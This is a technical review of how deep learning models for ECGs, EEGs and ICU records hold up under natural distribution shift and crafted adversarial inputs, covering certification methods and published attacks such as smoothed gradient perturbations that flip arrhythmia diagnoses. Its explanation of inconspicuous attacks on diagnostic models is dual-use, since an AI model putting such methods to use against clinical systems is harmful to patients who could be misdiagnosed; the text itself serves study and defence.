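# Robustness of deep learning models for clinical time series to adversarial inputs and natural distribution shift

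## Clinical time series and the ways their data change

A clinical time series is a sequence of measurements taken from one patient over time, such as the voltage trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG) or the blood pressures, oxygen levels and laboratory results recorded during a hospital stay. Deep learning models, neural networks with many layers, are used to detect abnormal heart rhythms in these series or to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), organ failure or death. A model is robust to the extent that its outputs stay correct when its inputs differ from its training data.

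Such a difference can be deliberate, as when someone alters an input, usually slightly, so that the model errs although the correct answer has not changed. The altered input is called a crafted input, or adversarial example. More often the difference is unintended and arises because patients, devices and hospital routines vary from place to place and year to year. This is called natural distribution shift.

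### Waveforms and hospital records

An ECG machine samples the voltage between electrodes on the skin several hundred times a second. At 500 samples a second, a ten-second recording with the standard 12 leads (12 views of the same heartbeat) contains 60,000 values, evenly spaced in time and with hardly any gaps. The electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, is similarly dense. *Uncertainty-aware learning from sparse, unlabelled, and out-of-distribution time series* (Vavaroutas, 2025) describes arrhythmia detection from ECGs and seizure recognition from EEGs as typical uses.

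Hospital records are sparse and irregular, so most cells are empty when the variables are placed on a common time grid. Staff and monitors record vital signs often, but staff order laboratory tests only occasionally. *Mind the Missing* (Kwon, Yoon and Lee, 2025) builds a model around this difference. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2016) represents such a record as three arrays: the values, a mask (1 where a value exists, 0 where it does not), and the time since each variable's last measurement. In the paper's worked example, a variable is 49 at time 0.1, unmeasured at 0.6, and 40 at 1.6. The mask for those steps is 1, 0, 1, and the time since the last measurement is 1.5 at the final step.

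The mask and the intervals carry information of their own because clinicians decide when to test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured this effect in *Biases in electronic health record data*, using regression models of three-year survival and the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count survived. The hour of the test mattered more than its result because the patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly sick. Whether the patient was already in hospital explained only part of this. For 174 types of test, adding the timing, the result or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of these, the timing predicted survival better than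 the result did.

The timing of measurements also reflects what staff believe about a patient. *Moving beyond the empty cell* cites an analysis of almost 25,000 intensive-care patients in which Black and Hispanic patients had their blood sugar measured 6% and 11% more often, respectively, than white patients, after adjustment for severity of illness and other conditions. A model that has learned to treat frequent testing as a sign of danger has partly learned the habits of one group of clinicians.

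### From a series to a risk score

In nearly all the networks, the last layer reduces its input to one number *s*, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns into a risk between 0 and 1. The networks differ in how they compute *s*.

A convolutional network slides short filters, each a small set of weights, along the series. At every position, it multiplies the samples under the filter by the weights and adds the results, so the response is strong wherever the filter's shape occurs, such as the steep upstroke of a heartbeat. Later layers combine these responses into longer patterns. The design suits waveforms, but it also works on hospital records once missing values are filled in. Thiagarajan, Rajan and Sattigeri (2018), in *Understanding Behavior of Clinical Models under Domain Shifts*, used a network with filters three time steps wide to recognise diseases from 76 intensive-care measurements.

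Recurrent networks read one time step after another and carry a memory along. At step *t* the network computes a new memory *h*(t) = Ψ(*x*(t), *h*(t−1)) from the current measurements and the previous memory, and the final memory feeds the risk score. In the plain version the training signal from early steps fades as the series gets longer. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) counters this with a separate long-term memory *C*, as Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, explain:

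*C*(t) = *f*(t) · *C*(t−1) + *i*(t) · *C′*(t)

Here *C′* is the candidate for new content, and the gates *f* and *i* are learned fractions between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has a single memory. Che and colleagues proposed GRU-D, which takes the mask as an input and lets an old reading decay towards the variable's average as the time since measurement grows. Its predictions therefore depend directly on the hospital's testing routine.

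A transformer processes the elements of a series together instead of step by step. For each element, it computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with every key, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and replaces the element with the weighted average of the values. A kidney test from admission can therefore directly affect how the model represents one taken two days later. Because the averaging ignores order, developers add an encoding of each element's time, which also lets them feed in irregular measurements without placing them on a regular time grid.

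Hospitals still commonly use logistic regression and boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it). These models usually take summaries of the time series as input, such as the latest value or the trend. Several of the best-documented clinical systems use these models, and findings about them may not hold for deep networks.

### Measures of performance and the public databases

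The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC does not measure how many alerts will be false. Clinicians judge that by the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, which depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Suppose an alert catches 80% of the patients who develop sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Its PPV is 47% on a ward where 10% of patients develop sepsis and 14% on a ward where 2% do, even though the AUROC can be the same on both.

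The AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision (another name for PPV) against recall (the share of true cases caught) as the alert threshold changes. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the outcome's frequency, so 0.4 is poor if half the patients have the outcome and very good if one in a hundred does. Comparing AUPRC between hospitals with different event rates therefore requires care.

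Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk will have the outcome. Statisticians often summarise calibration with an intercept, ideally 0, and a slope, ideally 1.

External validation means testing a model on data from a site that supplied none of its training data. The training site is called the source and the new site the target. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models on summary features from 7,762 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 hospitals in a separate database. Only the second test is external. For the models given physiological trends, AUROC was 0.870 in Boston and 0.819 at the other hospitals, so they ranked patients less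 well there. However, the calibration intercept and slope, ideally 0 and 1, were 0.54 and 1.28 in Boston and 0.07 and 1.15 at the other hospitals, so the predicted probabilities were better calibrated in the external test.

A few public databases supply most of the data for this research:

- **MIMIC-III** covers over 58,000 admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, from two successive recording systems, CareVue and MetaVision.
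- **MIMIC-IV** continues it at the same hospital; version 3.1 runs from 2008 to 2022, so the two overlap and are not independent.
- **eICU** pools intensive-care stays from more than 200 hospitals across the United States.
- **AmsterdamUMCdb** holds about 23,000 intensive-care admissions to a Dutch university hospital between 2003 and 2016.
- **PTB-XL** is a German collection of nearly 22,000 ten-second, 12-lead ECGs with cardiological labels, recorded between 1989 and 1996.

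### Natural distribution shift

Let X stand for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, define a shift as any difference between the joint distribution P(X,Y) in the training data and the one in the test data. The joint distribution splits in two ways, which *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics* sets out as the basis for naming the types:

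P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

In **covariate shift**, the mix of patients, P(X), changes, but the risk for a patient with given measurements, P(Y|X), stays the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives an extreme example, in which a blood-glucose monitoring system is trained on obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese. The model must then make predictions for kinds of patients that were rare in its training data.

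**Label shift** is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y), while patients with the outcome and patients without it each look the same as before. For example, influenza has similar symptoms in January and July, but far more people have it in January. Bayes' rule gives the exact correction, which multiplies the odds a model assigns to a patient by the outcome's odds at the target divided by its odds at the source. A correct risk of 30% at a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease becomes about 17% at one where 5% do. All the scores move in the same direction and keep their order, so pure label shift spoils calibration and PPV but leaves AUROC unchanged.

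The last formal type is a **change in P(Y|X)**, often called concept shift, where the same measurements correspond to a different probability of the outcome. One example involves tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues note in the supplement to their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that older assays were positive almost exclusively after a heart attack, whereas newer high-sensitivity assays are positive in a variety of conditions. A model trained on the old assay will overestimate the probability of a heart attack when the new one is positive, and correcting for the frequency of heart attacks will not fix this.

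The terms for these changes vary. Clinical statisticians use "case-mix shift", "event-rate shift" and "predictor–outcome association shift", as in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Robustness to Dataset Shift* use "dataset shift" only for a change in P(Y|X), while most authors use it for all types of shift.

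Real shifts usually involve several changes at once. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a regression model for sepsis alerts, made by the records company Epic, because it was producing spurious alerts. In a letter, Finlayson and colleagues attribute the failure to the pandemic, which changed both who was in hospital and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The conditions that occur together can also vary with age. When Thiagarajan and colleagues divided MIMIC-III patients at age 60, they found that coronary disease, lipid disorders and high blood pressure tended to occur together in the older group. In the younger group, any one of these often occurred with chronic kidney disease or secondary hypertension instead.

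A detectable shift is not necessarily harmful. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares average heart rates in MIMIC-IV between 2008–2010 and 2020–2022 and reports a difference with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, although the means barely moved. With tens of thousands of stays, almost any change is statistically significant. Fernández-Narro and colleagues, by contrast, linked a drop in the performance of their random forests and boosted trees to the hospital's switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, a change in coding rather than in patients' health.

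### Changes in how hospitals measure

Changes in measurement are a fourth type, worth treating separately in practice although they don't fit neatly into the formal scheme. In waveforms, they come mostly from changes in equipment. Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTOOD*, describe a new ECG sensor as a change in P(X|Y), because the same heart condition produces a different trace. In hospital records, changes in measurement also include changes in which tests staff order and when.

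Jeanselme and colleagues formally define the second kind as "clinical presence shift". They separate a patient's true state X from the recorded part X*, and add two variables, O for which tests staff performed and E for the time since the last encounter. Only the distribution of O and E changes. The patients stay the same, and so does the risk of the outcome Y given their true state and the observation process. But P(X*) and P(Y|X*) both change, and because the model has only the recorded data, a change in routine looks like both covariate shift and concept shift.

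The fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes is recorded about two to four times as often in MIMIC-III as in eICU. Its recording frequency is about 0.06 in MIMIC-III and 0.015 to 0.025 across the regions of eICU, according to *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026).

Pike tested how such differences affect a model. He gave it first the latest measurements, then trends in the physiology, then features describing how often and when staff measured. He compared versions by log loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to what actually happened. Adding trends helped everywhere. Adding the timing features cut log loss by a further 0.0056 on later patients at the Boston hospital but raised it by 0.0011 in eICU, with a confidence interval that included zero. The timing features also made the model more sensitive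 to losing recent data. Deleting the last 12 hours of measurements raised log loss more than deleting the same number at random, by 0.032 with the timing features and 0.007 without them.

Two findings suggest that developers should not leave timing out. Pike trained models on eICU's many hospitals, and they kept the benefit of the timing features when he tested them on the Boston data, even after he cut the training set to the size of the Boston one. The features seem to be useful at other hospitals if the training data contain enough different routines, though he cautions that the databases also differ in patients and in definitions of variables. Jeanselme and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict survival together with the next tests and their timing. When they moved models from weekday to weekend admissions in MIMIC-III, those that ignored the observation process did worse. Moving from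 weekdays to weekends in the same hospital is a much milder change than moving to a different hospital, so the second result is weaker evidence about transfer between sites.

### Crafted inputs

For a model *f*, a patient's series *x* and the correct answer *y*, an attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise Loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, for example as the largest change to any single sample or as the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. MIT OpenCourseWare describes the defence as a nested problem, in which the developer chooses the weights that minimise this worst-case loss. A certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter the output. Some researchers use the term "naturally adversarial examples" for real, unaltered records that are hard to classify,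 but these records fall outside the definition because they involve no δ.

How well an attacker can search for a damaging input depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows which way to push every sample. White-box experiments come closer to the true worst case. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the scores or labels that come back. They can use many queries to estimate useful directions, or build a substitute model, attack it, and hope the attack also works on the original. These experiments resemble what an outsider could do. One possible motive, mentioned in the MIT notes, is to produce false diagnoses to collect reimbursement.

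An attacker's search can change a model's output far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the output is a linear score, the sum of each sample times its weight. An attacker who can move every sample by ε shifts each one up or down according to the sign of its weight, so the small effects add up, whereas random errors mostly cancel. For an ECG with 60,000 samples and equal weights, the attack moves the score about 245 times as far as typical random noise does (the square root of 60,000). Deep networks are not linear, but they often behave roughly linearly for small changes in the input, which is one reason a change too small for a cardiologist to notice can flip a diagnosis.

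Unlike adversarial perturbations, natural shift is often large, does not come from a search for inputs that make the model fail, and may change the right answer. Jeanselme and colleagues link the two problems with an inequality. If a change of hospital alters a patient's series by less than *r*, the expected change in the model's loss is at most the expected worst case over all perturbations smaller than *r*. Protection against attacks would then cover natural shift as well. But they say that distances between clinical series are hard to measure and unlikely to be negligible from one medical setting to another. The inequality also assumes that the correct answer, *y*, stays fixed. After a change of troponin assay, the same reading calls for a different answer, so a model whose output stays the same is wrong. Conversely, good average results at a new hospital do not show how the model would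 perform on a small change chosen by an attacker.

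## What mathematical guarantees cover

After choosing a perturbation budget, a developer can train the model on the most damaging changes the budget allows, and can also seek a certificate. Only the certificate guarantees robustness, and only to changes within the budget. The changes it covers therefore depend on how the developer measures the size of a change to a clinical time series.

### Training against the worst case

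Adversarial training makes the attacker's problem part of the training objective. For *n* training series *x*ᵢ with correct answers *y*ᵢ, and a network *f* with weights *w*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, write it as

min over *w* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ max over *a*ᵢ of Loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ, *w*), *y*ᵢ), subject to *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ) ≤ ε

The inner maximization represents the attacker's search, where *d* measures distance. Training alternates between this search and the outer minimization, which adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

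Solving the inner problem exactly is usually impractical for a deep network, so the software takes a number of gradient steps and trains on the worst change it has found. A better search may find a worse one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a history in which each new defence held until someone devised an attack it did not cover. The accuracy of adversarially trained models therefore has to be measured by experiment. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, also call the computation required for adversarial training prohibitive for ECG models.

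### What a certificate proves

A certificate of radius *r* for a classifier *F* at an input *x* is a proof that *F*(*x′*) = *F*(*x*) for every *x′* within distance *r* of *x*. The proof holds no matter how an attacker searches for adversarial inputs.

For a linear score, the proof is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 samples by 0.01, adds the results, and raises an alert when the total is above 0. An attacker who can change every sample by up to 0.1 can move the score by at most 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0. If a patient's score is 1.2, the worst attack lowers it to 0.2, which still raises the alert, so the model has a certificate for this patient at a budget of 0.1. Independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves the score by only about 0.03 (0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000).

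Suppose the sensor drifts and every reading comes out 0.5 too low. The score falls by 5, to −3.8, and the alert disappears. The certificate is still true, but it covers only changes within its budget of 0.1, and the offset is five times that. Budgets in ECG research are small. *SCAR* (2025) gives 10 microvolts as an example, about a hundredth of the height of a typical heartbeat's main spike. An electrode that shifts on the skin can move the baseline by far more than that.

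Deep networks need other methods of proof, such as interval bound propagation, which carries a range of values through the network instead of a single number. If a sample may lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the method computes the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer could take, then does the same for each later layer. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. The ranges widen from layer to layer, and Cullen and colleagues consider the method's time and memory requirements infeasible for complex networks or high-dimensional data.

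A Lipschitz bound is a number *L* such that the output never changes by more than *L* times the change in the input. In the linear example, *L* is 10, the sum of the weights, and 10 × 0.1 gives the exact worst case of 1.0. For a deep network, developers often multiply the bounds for each layer, which also multiplies any overestimates. If the bound for each of five layers is twice the true figure, the product is 32 times too large.

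*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) tests such a loose bound on EEGNet, a small convolutional network that recognises imagined movements from EEGs. At a budget of 0.25, the bound held for all nine people tested, yet an attack cut the network's accuracy by 25.7%. A limit on how far the output moves protects the predicted class only if it is small compared with that class's lead over the runner-up. The result is less damaging to certificates than the title suggests, because the bound is a theorem that could hardly have failed, and it does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

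Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The software adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a vote. A small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote shares cannot change much. If the winning class has at least a share *p*₀ of the votes and the runner-up at most *p*₁, the winner stays the same within the Euclidean radius

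*r* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₀) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₁))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, *r* is 0.64. That is the allowance for the whole series. Spread evenly over the 60,000 values of a 12-lead ECG, it permits a change of 0.0026 per value, about half a percent of the noise the method itself adds. The guarantee also belongs to the vote, not to the original network, and holds with a chosen level of confidence, because the software estimates the shares from a sample. Jia and Liao object that so many runs per prediction are too slow for real-time monitoring.

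None of these methods shows that a prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, with a constant vote share of 0.75. Every input receives a certificate, even though the classifier is useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive one, in which case the certificate applies to the wrong prediction.

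### Measuring the size of a change

In his dissertation, *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning*, Belkhouja (2024) identifies measuring the similarity between two series as the key difficulty in attacking and defending time-series models. The usual distances compare the series sample by sample, so a small delay looks like a large change.

Suppose an ECG trace is flat except for one sample of height 1, a crude heartbeat. If the beat arrives one sample late, which is 2 milliseconds at 500 samples a second, the Euclidean distance from the original trace is √2, about 1.4. If the beat is missing, the distance is only 1. A perturbation budget large enough to include the harmless delay therefore also includes the deletion, which ought to change the model's answer.

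The same thing happens in real recordings, such as WISDM, a collection of accelerometer signals from people doing everyday activities. Some WISDM signals from different activities lie within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) report in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* that standard attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series. Adversarial training at that budget may teach a network to label one activity as another.

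Their replacement is dynamic time warping (DTW), which lets one sample match several neighbouring samples in the other series and finds the cheapest alignment. For series *X* and *Z* of length *T*, it fills a table of costs by the rule

*C*(i, j) = *d*(*X*ᵢ, *Z*ⱼ) + min{*C*(i−1, j), *C*(i, j−1), *C*(i−1, j−1)}

and the distance is the last entry, *C*(T, T). For the crude heartbeat, the delay now costs 0 and the deletion still costs 1. Matching every sample with its exact counterpart is one of the permitted alignments and gives the squared Euclidean distance, so the DTW distance can never be larger than that. It follows that a DTW budget admits every change that the equivalent Euclidean budget admits, and others besides. A Euclidean certificate leaves those others open.

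Filling the table takes time proportional to *T*², which is slow when an attack needs hundreds of steps. Belkhouja and colleagues instead fix one random alignment per attack, which takes time proportional to *T*. The distance along any single alignment is at least the DTW distance, so keeping it within the budget keeps the DTW distance within the budget too. In tests that included public atrial fibrillation and heartbeat datasets, the attack succeeded on every series when it had access to the network's weights. For adversarial training, Belkhouja and colleagues use a related measure, the global alignment kernel, which sums over all alignments and so gives a smooth function to optimise.

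DTW can ignore differences in timing, which are often essential to a diagnosis in cardiology. Suppose two traces have the same number of identical beats, but one is regular and the other is as irregular as atrial fibrillation. If DTW can stretch the flat segments between beats freely, the distance between the traces is 0, and a guarantee based on that distance would require the model to give the same answer for both. Users therefore limit how far apart in time two matched samples can be. At 500 samples a second, a limit of four samples allows a shift of 8 milliseconds.

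*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) uses that same limit in the first certificate stated in DTW distance. The certificate covers anomaly detectors, which flag unusual stretches of a series, and the paper leaves classification to future work. The method starts from a Euclidean radius *r* obtained by smoothing and calculates how small the DTW distance must be to keep an input within that radius. Let *R* be the combined size of the largest differences between each sample and its neighbours within the limit. If *r* is no greater than *R*, the certified DTW radius is 0. In the crude heartbeat, the spike and its four neighbours on each side each have a largest difference of 1, so *R* = √9 = 3. The radius of 0.64 calculated above is well below 3, so the certified DTW radius here is 0. Steep waveforms such as ECGs are thus hard to certify by this method.

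Across benchmarks that include spacecraft telemetry and credit-card transactions, the share of inputs with any certificate ranges from 11% to over 99%, and the average radius ranges from 0.011 to 0.351. The detector with the highest share, 99.86%, had an AUROC of 0.900 on the credit-card data before smoothing and 0.300 after. In practice, it comes close to the useless classifier that Cullen and colleagues describe.

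### Limits on statistical features

A different approach drops the comparison of samples and limits how far summary statistics may move. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, require that

|*S*ᵢ(*X*adv) − *S*ᵢ(*X*)| ≤ εᵢ for every feature *S*ᵢ and every channel

The chosen features are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy their extremes are). Within limits on these features, the attack can transform the signal by a polynomial, *a*₀ + *a*₁*X* + *a*₂*X*², instead of only adding a perturbation. It searches for the coefficients that produce the wrong class. The limits exclude some changes that would alter the signal's true class, but they don't depend on the order of the samples. An ECG played backwards has the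 same values for all five features as the original.

Their certificate covers shifts in the mean of a series. The software classifies the series many times with zero-mean noise and many times with noise that also shifts each channel by a constant, compares the votes, and derives the largest shift δ that cannot change the winning class. On WISDM, about 28% of test signals had a certified δ of at least 1. This kind of guarantee would suit the drifting sensor in the linear example, where the offset of 0.5 is a shift in the mean.

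The paper claims that the prediction holds for every signal whose channel means lie within δ of the original's. That cannot be true in general, since a flat line and a normal heartbeat can have the same mean. The derivation supports only a guarantee that constant offsets will not change the model's vote over noisy copies of the signal. None of the paper's nine datasets is clinical.

### The worst group of patients under a stated shift

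The guarantees described so far each apply to one patient's series. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) instead change the mix of patients and estimate how badly a trained model could perform on average, without needing data from a second hospital.

The user sorts the variables into *W*, whose distribution may shift, *Z*, whose distribution must stay fixed, and the rest, *V*. The joint distribution then splits into P(*V* | *W*, *Z*) · P(*W* | *Z*) · P(*Z*), and only P(*W* | *Z*) changes. To study a shift in testing habits, for example, *W* is whether staff ordered a laboratory test and *Z* is the patient's demographics and disease status, so the shift is in P(test order | demographics, disease).

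The user also picks a share 1 − α of the patients to keep. The method looks for the selection *h*, a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of *W* and *Z*, that gives the highest average loss:

*R*(α) = max over *h* of E[*h*(*W*, *Z*) · μ(*W*, *Z*)] / (1 − α), subject to E[*h*(*W*, *Z*) | *Z*] = 1 − α

Here μ is the expected loss for patients with given *W* and *Z*. The constraint keeps the same share of every demographic and disease group, so the method cannot produce a bad result by choosing older or sicker patients. If the model errs more often on tested patients in some group, the method selects those patients first. The software learns μ from part of the data, along with the cut-off that separates the worst share within each group. It then applies both to the remaining patients and corrects for errors in the learned functions, which gives an estimate with confidence intervals.

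The method was applied to two sepsis models, both of them random forests (averages of many decision trees) rather than deep networks. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other with a procedure meant to make it stable when testing habits change. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, 2.1% of them with sepsis, and the evaluation used 10,000 held-out patients.

A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but a test-order rate of 23%, against 11% at the first. The worst-case subsample containing 39% of the first hospital's patients also had a rate of 23%. The ordinary model's estimated accuracy on this subsample roughly matched its real accuracy at the second hospital, which was well inside the 95% confidence interval. Test orders were less closely correlated with sepsis in smaller subsamples, so the model should do worst in hospitals that test widely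 instead of selectively. Still, doubling the test rate reduced accuracy only slightly. The model trained for stability held up better, and the difference was significant for subsamples of 10% or less. The ordinary model beat qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on every subsample.

This worst-case estimate is one of the few that have been checked against a real hospital, but the check was a single comparison between related hospitals. The choice of loss matters more. The curves show plain accuracy, and where 2.1% of patients have sepsis, a model that never predicts it is 97.9% accurate, so the curves show little about missed cases. A user concerned about missed cases would have to specify a different loss.

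The method also assumes that the hospital knows every patient's outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) addresses covariate shift when outcomes are recorded only for some patients. It estimates the loss in a particular target population, not in the worst one.

### What the user must name, and changes in P(Y|X)

Each method answers a question that its user has to pose in advance.

| Method | What the user names | What stays open |
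|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Distance, budget and search procedure | Any attack the search missed |
| Interval or Lipschitz certificate | Distance and radius | Larger changes, such as sensor drift |
| Randomised smoothing | Noise level and confidence | Changes beyond a usually small radius |
| DTW certificate of Liu and colleagues | Alignment limit, noise level and confidence | Longer delays; steep signals may get no certificate |
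| Mean-shift certificate of Belkhouja and Doppa | Noise distribution | Changes in the signal's shape |
| Worst subsample of Subbaswamy and colleagues | Shifting variables, fixed variables, share of patients and loss | Shifts in other variables; situations absent from the data |

Guarantees about input perturbations do not cover changes in P(Y|X), whatever distance or radius they use, because P(Y|X) can change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose that 80% of patients with a certain set of readings are having a heart attack, and the model predicts one for all of them, so it is wrong for 20%. The hospital then adopts a more sensitive troponin assay, and among patients with the same readings only 40% are having a heart attack. The perturbation is zero, which is within any radius, so the certificate holds and the prediction does not change, but the error rate rises to 60%. Adversarial training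 does not cover such changes either, because its objective pairs every altered series *x*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ with the original label *y*ᵢ.

Distributional methods can also cover shifts in the outcome itself, if the user specifies them. The framework of Subbaswamy and colleagues lets the outcome shift while the readings are held fixed. Keeping a share 1 − α of patients can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/(1 − α), so the rise in errors from 20% to 60% would require a subsample of a third of patients or fewer. Anchor regression, a training method for linear models, likewise protects only against shifts of a stated strength in directions already visible in the training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events there never occur in the emergency department. Similarly for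 the assay, if the old records contain no patient with a positive troponin test and a healthy heart, reweighting them cannot produce one.

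## Experiments with crafted inputs

Few clinical networks have any kind of certificate limiting how far a small input change can move the output. The practical way to test the others is to attack them and count the errors. A successful attack proves that a damaging input exists within the allowed perturbation size, but a failed attack does not rule one out. Most published attacks target ECG classifiers, and a few target models that use hospital records.

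### Smooth changes to a heart tracing

The best-known experiment is in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019), a preprint that *Nature Medicine* published in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. *ECGadv* (2019), which also attacked ECG classifiers, had appeared four months earlier. But later studies of attacks and defences have often reused the method of Han and colleagues, so their result is the usual point of comparison.

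The study used 8,528 single-lead ECG recordings, 9 to about 60 seconds long, from a public 2017 competition. Of these, 5,076 showed a normal rhythm, 758 atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), 2,415 some other rhythm and 279 mostly noise. A 13-layer convolutional network trained on 90% of the recordings reached an accuracy of 0.88 on the rest.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

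*x*′ ← clip(*x*′ + α · sign(∇Loss(*f*(*x*′), *y*)))

At each step, PGD moves every sample in the signal by α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any total change larger than the limit ε. Because it uses only the sign of the gradient, a sample that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. After enough steps, most samples are ε above or below their original values, and the perturbation jumps between these two levels. On an ECG, the jumps look like small square waves, which a heart does not produce.

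Smoothing a finished perturbation would remove the jumps, but it could remove the effect as well. If neighbouring samples alternate between +10 and −10, their average is close to 0. Han and colleagues put the smoothing inside the search instead. They define the altered tracing as

*x*adv(θ) = *x* + (1/*m*) Σᵢ θ ⊛ *K*ᵢ

Here θ is a raw perturbation and ⊛ stands for convolution. Each of the *m* = 5 kernels *K*ᵢ is a bell-shaped set of weights, between 5 and 19 samples wide, that replaces a value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The search adjusts θ but computes the loss on the smoothed tracing, so it favours changes that remain after the averaging. Because the weights of each kernel sum to 1, the smoothed perturbation stays within the budget of 10 units of the recording, which *SCAR* gives as 10 microvolts.

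The attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test tracings that the network had originally classified correctly. For tracings with atrial fibrillation, the target label was always "normal", an error that could leave a patient untreated. For the other classes, any wrong label counted as a success.

Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then compared 250 altered tracings with their originals. On average, they judged that 246.5 of the pairs belonged to the same class, so in their view the alteration had changed the correct class in 1.4% of pairs. In a second test, they tried to tell the altered tracing from the original in 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time with standard PGD and 62% with the smooth attack, where guessing would give 50%. On the smooth attack, the specialist scored 65% and the other clinician 59%. Someone guessing on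 100 pairs will score between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time, so the specialist probably noticed some difference. However, both clinicians could see the original beside the altered version, which a doctor in a clinic could not.

Han and colleagues also tested whether such inputs are isolated. They made 1,000 versions of one altered tracing by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. Across the test set, the network still misclassified 87.6% of the altered tracings after the same treatment. The damaging inputs therefore form a region around the original tracing. Every trial started from an input that the attack had already found, so the results do not show that noise alone would move a normal recording into that region.

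The 74% figure comes from one network and one budget. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, ran the smooth attack with the same budget against an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 68.9%, a much smaller loss. With a budget five times as large, it fell to 3.3%. An attacker needs a larger change to defeat an ensemble, but the ensemble still fails within this range of budgets.

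### Slow changes and imitated disease

Smoothing confines an attack to slow changes, to which these networks seem most vulnerable. When attacks altered one frequency band at a time, changes between 0 and 5 Hz did the most damage to both heartbeat classifiers and networks that detect seizures in EEGs. Shielding the 5 to 20 Hz band, which contains much of the heartbeat's main spike, made the ECG networks more robust, so their vulnerability is not limited to the lowest band. The EEG networks remained highly sensitive to slow waves even under strict limits on the spectrum. Rare classes were affected more than common ones.

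Filters do not solve this problem. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical processing chain that keeps frequencies from 0.5 to 50 Hz, which removes baseline drift and power-line hum but lets through nearly all of the sensitive band. Ordinary body movement also disturbs an ECG at 1 to 10 Hz, so a filter strict enough to stop the attack would also remove frequencies that the heartbeat occupies.

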